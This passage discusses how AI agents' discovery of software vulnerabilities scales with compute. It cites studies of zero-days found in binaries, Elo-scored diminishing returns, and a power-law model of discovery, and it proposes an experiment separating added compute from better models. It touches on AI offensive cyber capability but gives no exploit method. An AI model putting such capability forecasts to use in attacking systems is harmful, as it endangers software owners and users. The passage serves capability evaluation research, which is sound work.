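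AI agents already find flaws by reasoning about programs. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) describes an agent that examines commercial software without its source code. The work uncovered 39 zero-days in Windows services and drivers and earned $203,000 in bounties. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues used one general procedure to look for flaws in targets as different as the Linux kernel, device firmware and web applications. These results show that the method works on real products, but we can't tell from a total of 39 whether the last flaw took twice as much effort to find as the first or a thousand times as much.

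Reasoning attackers probably face diminishing returns too. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured how four AI agent systems improved on four benchmarks as they used more computing, from 100,000 to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes). It scored their solutions with Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A lead of 400 points means winning ten times for every loss. The agents kept improving, but eventually each tenfold increase in computing brought no more improvement than the one before, and often less. At that stage, splitting the budget among several separate attempts could work better than continuing a long one. The ratings measured solution quality, so they don't translate directly into a number of vulnerabilities.

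The extrapolation depends heavily on how quickly flaws get harder to find. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the rate of discovery as a power of time. In a simple version, the rate after time t is proportional to 1/t^α, where a larger α means that flaws get harder to find more quickly. If α is 1, the total number found grows with the logarithm of time, much as Böhme and Falk observed. If α is ½, it grows with the square root of time, so finding ten times as many flaws takes 100 times as long, which a rich attacker could afford. In the model's scenarios, simple fuzzers stop finding flaws within months, while more creative searchers are still finding them ten years later. But these results depend on the chosen values, and nobody can infer the right α for a superhuman attacker from the history of human ones.

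Giving an attacker more computing is therefore a different kind of improvement from replacing it with a better attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through Zero Energy, but its failures were a poor guide to how GPT-6 Astra would do, which succeeded every time a few months later. Researchers could separate the two effects by running one model on a fixed set of programs with 1, 10 and 100 times a baseline amount of computing, counting the flaws it finds at each level, and then repeating the experiment with its successor.
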